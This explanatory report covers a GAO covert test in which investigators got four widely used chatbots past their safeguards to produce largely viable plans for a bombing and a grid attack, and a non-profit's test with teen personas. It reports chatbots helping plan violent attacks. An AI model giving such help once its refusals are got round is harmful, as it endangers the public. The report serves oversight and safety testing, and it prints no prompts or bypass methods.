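MeriTalk (2026) reports that GAO used survey and web traffic data to pick four widely used American chatbots. It randomly assigned two to a scenario about a mass-casualty bombing and two to one about an attack on the electricity grid. Safeguards stopped some requests, but the investigators got past them and obtained usable information from each chatbot in less than 12 hours. They checked the information with research, surveillance and outside experts, and judged the resulting plans largely viable. They had also drawn on other sources and their own experience, so the plans did not come entirely from the chatbots.

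GAO ran only one test per service, so it could not estimate how often each one fails or rank them. It also did not compare the chatbots with ordinary internet searches. IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026) reports that GAO accepts that a controlled comparison would be useful but considers any gain in speed outside the scope of its work. The tests are therefore good evidence that the safeguards could fail, but weak evidence that the chatbots help attackers more than internet searches would. Some of the information the chatbots gave was also wrong, including maps and the date of an event.

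The companies said they had improved their safeguards since the tests. OpenAI gave its newer GPT-6 Astra model the requests that had produced 325 earlier responses, and reported that the model generally refused more often or gave safer answers. GAO's report doesn't independently verify this.

Organisations outside government can also test models. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, tested ten chatbots with CNN in late 2025, using accounts that claimed to belong to 13-year-old boys. Eight would help plan violent attacks, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. The centre could use the same approach to check whether the public version of a model behaves like the one it received before launch. NHTSA similarly buys cars from dealers for its safety tests.

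Covert testers can't access an unreleased model, a version with its safeguards removed, or a model available only to a developer's staff and trusted partners. Their findings can also come late. GAO's report came out about six months after its tests, and by then the companies had newer models on the market. A developer may also notice the testing, and one company suspended an investigator's account after GAO had finished.

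GAO's distance from the companies also limited what it could learn about why the safeguards failed. An outsider with an ordinary account can rarely identify the cause, while the testers of Anthropic's classifiers had the company's design documents.

Even GAO, an independent body, had a "rigorous internal debate" about whether to release its work, according to Kevin Walsh, the GAO director responsible for it, in Cybernews' *Government investigators got four AI chatbots to plan terror attacks in hours* (2026). GAO published its conclusions but withheld the prompts, its methods of getting past the safeguards, and the name of the service behind each result. Readers therefore can't repeat the tests or tell which product had which fault. Anthropic asked for more detail so that it could reproduce the results and perhaps strengthen its safeguards, according to Scripps News' *Generative AI can plan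 attacks, according to government report*. GAO could give each company its own results privately, but the public would still have to trust the company's account of any repairs.

GAO made no recommendations because it was reviewing private products rather than a government programme. Senator Maggie Hassan, who requested the tests, is expected to chair the Senate's homeland security committee in the new Congress. She plans to look into requiring more rigorous safety testing, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026). If the requirement included access before release, testing could cover the models that GAO's investigators could not reach.
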